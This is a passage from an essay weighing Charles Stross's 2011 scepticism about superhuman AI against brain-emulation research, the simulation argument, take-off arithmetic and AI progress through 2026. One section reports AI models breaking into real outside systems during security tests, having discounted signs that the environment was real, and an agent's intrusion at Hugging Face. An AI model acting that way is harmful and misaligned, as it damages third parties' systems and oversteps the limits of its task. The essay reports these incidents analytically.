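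*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of the field, reaches a similar view with more numbers, and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It uses "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate her style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

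By their figures, the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than a larval fish's. The best human sample is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of one whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

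Recording a brain at work is harder still. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while being able to tell each neuron apart. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future, because the brain has to be alive during the recording. They hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They do not know which biological details an emulation would need, but the candidates they list include hormones and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Stross had named both in his emailed answers to the LessWrong member in 2011 as possible "gotchas" in building a working model of the brain.

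### Was the body the hard part?

Recent work by the company Eon Systems bears directly on Stross's guess about bodies. In March 2026 the company joined Shiu's brain model to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The simulated fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model responds, a few of its output neurons steer the body, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

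Eon's fly is less complete than the video suggests. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying commands down from the brain, and Eon used a handful. Those few neurons adjust controllers that move the legs, which other researchers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. Eon calls the visual system somewhat "decorative". The company had nevertheless announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critic rejected that headline claim but did not object to the technical write-up and thought the engineering useful. Mineault was equally firm in September 2026, after people on social media had used fly connectomes to play video games. The maker of one demonstration admitted that his fly had over-learned a single track of the game and made little use of what it saw.

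Such demonstrations can easily mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues took a network based on the connectome of the nematode worm, which has no legs, and used machine learning to connect it to a simulated fly body, which then walked. With enough training, the layer between brain and body can produce lifelike movement even when the brain is modeled on the wrong animal, so a plausible gait is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly.

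Eon's engineers had the most trouble at the same place. They could manage running a brain simulation beside a physics simulation, but they had to decide how much a given neuron's firing should change the speed of a turn, and they chose some of those numbers by hand. Biology also supports Stross. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord. It reports that the neurons controlling a body part usually get their strongest input from sensors in that same part, and only weak connections from the higher regions of the brain. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson, a member of the team, suggests that such local loops drive most actions. She compared the earlier maps to "a brain in a vat", the phrase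 Stross had used for what we did not evolve to be. The team inferred these loops from anatomy and still has to test them in living flies.

Stross was right that the body would need serious attention, but I doubt that it is the hardest part, as he claimed. Eon could use a decent existing model of a fly's body, while its brain model has no learning, no hunger and hardly any hormones. Nobody can yet scan a human brain in the detail an upload would need, let alone run one. Hanson asked whether AI or uploads would come first, and the evidence now strongly favours AI, which already does much of the neuron tracing that any future upload would depend on.

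### Bostrom's arithmetic

Stross saw the appeal of the simulation argument as a way to believe in an afterlife without a god, and thought it would make a good basis for a "postmodern high-tech religion". But he found it untestable and doubted that anyone would bother to simulate us.

Bostrom did not argue in 2003 that we live in a simulation. He argued that at least one of these three statements is very likely true:

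1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run simulations of their ancestors.
2. Almost none of those that could run many such simulations do so.
3. We are almost certainly living in one.

The reasoning is mostly a matter of counting. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the necessary stage and run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction f of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

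f = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in 100,000 runs ancestor simulations, but that it runs a million of them. Then p is 0.00001, N is 1,000,000 and pN is 10, so f is 10/11, or about 91%. Out of 100,000 civilisations there would be 100,000 real histories and a million simulated ones. If that civilisation ran only a thousand simulations, pN would be 0.01 and f about 1%. In general, f is close to one when pN is much larger than one, and close to zero when pN is much smaller than one.

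In his reply to Stross, Hanson agreed that only a tiny fraction of our distant descendants would want to simulate us, but said the key question is how that fraction, multiplied by their vast number, compares with the number of real ancestors. If one in a billion people in a civilisation of 10^15 ran a single simulation, they would produce a million simulations. Moravec had already made the same point in the last paragraph of *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which Stross quoted. Moravec argued that superminds could replay our entire history many times over using only an infinitesimal part of their energy, so the present moment "almost certainly is" one of the replays.

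His suspicion about dull ancestors supports Bostrom's second statement, but he needs it to hold almost without exception. The same is true of his ethical worry about whether it is genocide to simulate a world whose conscious inhabitants commit genocide. Such scruples might lead most advanced civilisations to ban ancestor simulations, but the ban would have to be nearly universal and very well enforced to keep f small.

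### What anyone could test

The claim that we are simulated may be untestable, as Stross said and Moravec had conceded before him. A sufficiently careful simulator could hide any evidence of the simulation. But people can dispute the premises of the argument for it. The argument assumes that software can be conscious, that advanced civilisations could have enough computing power to run the simulations, and that if 91% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, you should be 91% confident that you are one of them.

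A reader of Stross's post objected to this last step. He thought it was like calculating the odds that you are you, out of six billion people, and concluding that you are not. I don't think the comparison works. Everybody is some particular person, so being one is no surprise, but Bostrom is asking which of two groups you belong to. If ten tickets in eleven are red and you have not looked at yours, red is the better bet. The objection is stronger against the assumption that you have no evidence about which group you are in, because somebody who thinks software cannot feel anything will take her own feelings as proof that she is not software.

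The physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage (2012) proposed a test of the simulation hypothesis in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. They supposed that the simulators represent space as a cubic grid, as physicists do when they simulate quarks. The most energetic cosmic rays would then behave slightly differently along the axes of the grid than in other directions. Finding that pattern would be startling, though space might have such a structure without any simulator. Its absence would rule out only a coarse grid of this type, and the simulators might use some other method.

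The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculated how much energy it would take to simulate the visible universe, the Earth, or a low-resolution Earth that still agrees with what our instruments detect. He found all three out of reach for simulators who live under our laws of physics. We could still be simulated if the simulators live under different laws, but assuming this considerably weakens Bostrom's argument, because he reasons from what civilisations like ours could do later. A better defence is that Bostrom's argument doesn't require simulating a whole planet. He proposed simulating human brains and filling in the rest only where somebody is looking, so Vazza's limit applies only if those shortcuts would be detectable.

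In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2025) challenged another intuition, that a simulated universe must be simpler than the one containing the computer. He proved that under certain assumptions a universe can contain a computer that simulates that entire universe, including the computer itself. This isn't evidence that we are simulated, but it complicates any argument that sorts all universes into real and simulated ones before counting them.

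Whether we live in a simulation doesn't affect when, or whether, machines will overtake us. A LessWrong member noticed this and wondered why Stross had included the subject. Bostrom's third statement requires enormous computers and conscious software, so evidence that uploading can never work would count against it. But if we found out that we are simulated, we would learn nothing about the AI of the next few decades, except that someone outside the simulation might be able to switch it off.

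## Stross's later views and the record of AI since 2011

After June 2011 Stross wrote less about what machines might do and more about where the idea of a singularity came from and who profits from it. His follow-up post that July was about Nikolai Fedorov, a 19th-century Russian thinker who believed humanity's common task was to resurrect everyone who had ever died. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), a comic novel he wrote with Cory Doctorow, takes place after much of humanity has left Earth to live as software. A technophobic Welshman has to serve on a jury that decides whether the emigrants' latest inventions are safe for the people who stayed behind.

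### A guest's arithmetic

The most technical case on Stross's blog against a take-off came from a guest, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam repeated Stross's joke about a self-driving car with opinions and asked why any company would pay for decades of research into sentience that gave it no advantage. People would like an AI secretary, he wrote, but it could "be all artifice". Naam also argued, as Stross had not, that even an AI that improves itself might not get very far.

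Suppose that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor would manage an improvement of only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking until the total levelled off at twice the first AI's intelligence. Each factor is the square root of the one before, and

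2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2

The ceiling in Naam's numbers depends on the unstated assumption that every AI gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch. If each one can build on the work already done, the same square law gives AIs of roughly 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8 times the team's intelligence, with no ceiling. This growth is still steady, not explosive, so his main point survives. But nobody knows whether the difficulty really grows as the square, and a different rate would change the result considerably.

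The novelist William Hertling replied that February. He didn't expect a hard take-off either, because an AI that needs 10,000 computers would take 1.4 years to test one round of 1,000 improvements at 12 hours each. He expected a slow take-off instead. Moore's law would let the same AI run on 100 computers ten years later and on a single computer ten years after that, so one expensive machine would eventually be followed by many.

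Hertling also disputed the claim that there is no demand for humanlike AI. When he asked a conference audience who would want Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, more than half raised their hands. His better argument was about customer service, where an automated agent has to please the customer while controlling costs. The agent needs goals and some freedom in how to meet them, so a company can have ordinary business reasons to want "something like opinions."

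### Corporations as slow AIs

In December 2017 Stross gave a keynote, *Dude, you broke the future!*, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Stross (2017) called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and traced it to Fedorov through Fedorov's disciple, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. The resemblance is clear, but it is weak evidence of descent, since people who want to avoid death can think of technological resurrection without reading Russian theology. He also said that hardly anyone wanted human-like, self-directed AI "except some freaks in university cognitive science departments". This was already out of date, because DeepMind had been working openly towards general AI since 2010 and OpenAI since 2015.

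In the rest of the talk, Stross accepted much of what his critics had told him in 2011. He described corporations as old, slow AIs because they are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Whatever else a corporation does, it has to make money, or a bigger one will take it over. Stross called making money an instrumental goal, as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, and described how companies lobby, bribe and capture regulators to protect their income. Boing Boing summarised his view that billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers their fears of the businesses they nominally command.

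If a company with no human drives of its own can gather resources and weaken the rules that restrain it, a program might do so too. Stross made this point in passing when he warned that law would be even less effective against "true AIs" that change too fast for it. This greatly weakens his earlier reassurance that machines are safe as long as nobody gives them ambitions.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 talk at the University of Edinburgh, Stross said he was "not a believer in the AI singularity", meaning a "brain-in-a-box" that improves itself until nobody can keep up. He worried instead about opaque software that absorbs society's prejudices and makes decisions nobody can question. He sounded firmer in the talk than in the comments under his 2011 post.

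He next criticised the people who pay for the technology. The title of his November 2023 talk in Stuttgart refers to the "Torment Nexus", an internet joke about a company that proudly builds the terrible device from a novel written to warn against building it. In a passage quoted by Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, he apologised for his own part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. In another, reproduced by Willison (2023), he wrote that these men had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s "and mistook a dystopia for a road map". This is hard to reconcile with his argument of 2011, because if rich people are spending billions to build what they read about in science fiction, somebody wants it.

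### "Autocomplete on steroids"

Stross has not revised his 2011 claims in anything he has written about language models, though he now gives different reasons. In December 2025, he wrote on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, that these models "are not intelligent". He argued that a model answers a question with something shaped like an answer, and that this impresses chief executives because so much of their job is judging between plausible arguments. They then order everybody else to use it, he wrote. He cited a study in which programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had become 19% slower. The study tested tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

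Stross declared in *LLMs are spam generators* that the world had reached the "spamularity". When a developer objected that he found the models useful, Stross replied on Mastodon that the man was using code generators, which were "not the same thing". But code is the use that matters most for Stross's forecast, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing code.

In August 2026 Stross wrote that he saw no reason to credit language models with sentience, since they have no bodies and cannot connect their words with anything in the world. He argued that people imagine a mind behind the text because humans evolved to look for intentions everywhere. *August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes the passage. He may well be right about sentience, but in 2011 he himself expected useful machines to do without it, so we cannot infer from its absence how capable machines can become.

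His fiction has moved the same way. His two space operas in progress share a setting with no general AI, no superintelligence and, he wrote in *Charlie's Diary*, "above all no singularity". According to the newsletter *Welcome to May 17, 2026*, he has said that the singularity in *Accelerando* was simple extrapolation, because the direction of events was obvious in the late 1990s. This doesn't mean he changed his mind, since a novelist can extrapolate a trend without expecting the result to happen.

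### Somebody wanted it

Stross's forecast that nobody would want human-equivalent AI has failed if "human-equivalent" refers to ability. The largest AI companies openly pursue general and superhuman AI, and their leaders often say it is near. *August 2026 AI links* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that we are already in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said we were only in its "foothills".

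Altman has a product to sell, so results are better evidence than his statements. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, while the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

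If the phrase refers to human motives, Stross's prediction was much more accurate. No laboratory is trying to build an AI mathematician that gets moody or needs sleep. Companies train their models to be helpful and to stay within the task, which is close to what he thought customers would pay for.

### The serving hand

Stross's most accurate prediction was about what people would use AI for. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They browse, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, often without waiting for an instruction, as Fortune described that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In 2011 Stross described almost exactly this kind of machine, one that senses what its owner needs and provides it. He was wrong to treat AI that serves people as an alternative to a directing intelligence, because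 OpenAI also produced the proof about matrix multiplication.

AI systems built to serve people can also do damage while carrying out their assigned tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

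Sceptics object to how people describe such incidents. Doctorow (2026), in *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, insisted that the technology "didn't 'go rogue'" and thought that people inside AI companies had badly frightened themselves. An essay excerpted in *August 2026 AI links* gives a fuller argument about an AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It attributes the intrusion to a vast number of blind attempts at machine speed, one of which made progress, within software that kept steering the system towards its goal, rather than to a mind.

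That description can be correct and still count against Stross's argument. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its models wanted anything for themselves. They did harm while pursuing somebody else's goal, which fits the instrumental-goal reply of 2011 better than it fits the idea of a machine with ambitions. The support for that reply is modest, however, because the testers had asked for break-ins. The models did not have to discover that breaking in would be useful, and they were not trying to gain power or avoid being switched off.

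### An outburst, but of what?

The hard take-off, one of the outcomes Stross ruled out, has not happened. No AI has gone from human level to far beyond it within months, and no single machine has become far more capable than the rest.

The slow version is much harder to dismiss. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.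 If AI improves the algorithms that make it more capable, the result is the loop I. J. Good described.

But a loop need not speed up. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a task needs a thirty-sixth of the computing after two years. This is exponential, but an intelligence explosion would require AI's own work to raise the yearly factor. Naam had used Intel to make the same distinction. The company employed tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and software can't supply the data centres that provide it.

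Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan gave another reason for caution in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of the effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended tasks. Mathematics and code mostly belong to the first group, so the most spectacular results of 2026 may exaggerate AI's general progress.

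Ordinary economic figures fit Stross's view better than Vinge's. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December that a quarter of American businesses used AI. But these figures are a poor test of a take-off in its early years, because a laboratory can double the ability of its models long before an insurance company rewrites its procedures. Stross also made a forecast about the machines themselves, and that part is now in serious doubt.

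### The show-stopper that stopped nothing

The ethical obstacle has had even less effect than Stross's critics expected. In 2014, Naam asked what investor would want to deal with a program that might have a right to privacy or a vote. Hertling answered that moral problems had not prevented nuclear bombs or biological weapons.

So far, lawmakers have mostly acted to deny machines rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Some AI companies have been more generous. Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it gave some of them the ability to end abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which goes a small way towards addressing Stross's question about whether switching off a program is murder.

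None of this has stopped laboratories from training new models, and no government is known to have restricted AI research for the sake of the AI. Developers of language models face nothing like the limits on embryo research that Stross had in mind. He could fairly reply that the obstacle he described applied to conscious machines and that today's models are not conscious. But the companies cannot be sure of that, and they have continued to build them.

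### Chips

Stross said in a 2011 comment that lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon, would soon reach its last generation. In *Charlie's Diary* in autumn 2025, he wrote that Moore's law had been near its end for over a decade and that the remaining improvement came mainly from doing many calculations in parallel. He called AI data centres a bubble and expected people to run whatever models proved useful on their own hardware.

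Stross had a point about chips. Manufacturers have kept shrinking circuits by printing them with extreme ultraviolet light, which entered mass production around 2019, but progress has become slower and much more expensive. The slowdown mattered less for AI than he supposed, because neural networks are unusually well suited to parallel computing, and a company can add computing power by buying 100,000 more of the same chip.

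In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet, which set off the boom in neural networks, trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. At full speed the cards could have done about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in that time. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A model that took a tenth of that number would have needed over six million times as much computing as AlexNet. Hertling's forecast erred in the opposite direction. He expected the growth to come from Moore's law, but much of it came from higher spending.

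### The toilet and the jeans

In emailed answers in June 2011, Stross described one milestone as a household robot that could clean a toilet or hem a pair of jeans. Both jobs involve awkward shapes, and cloth is especially hard for robots to handle because it changes shape whenever they touch it.

Robots have become much better at working in places built for people. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept, and the parts were rigid and already in roughly the right place. General-purpose language models are less reliable. In the same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several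 of them control of a simulated humanoid for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

A robot that fails four times in a hundred may be tolerable on a supervised production line, but few people would trust it to sew their clothes unsupervised. On this evidence, Stross's milestone has not been met. If he meant that a machine would have to master such chores before it could rival people at abstract thought, AI has developed in the opposite order.
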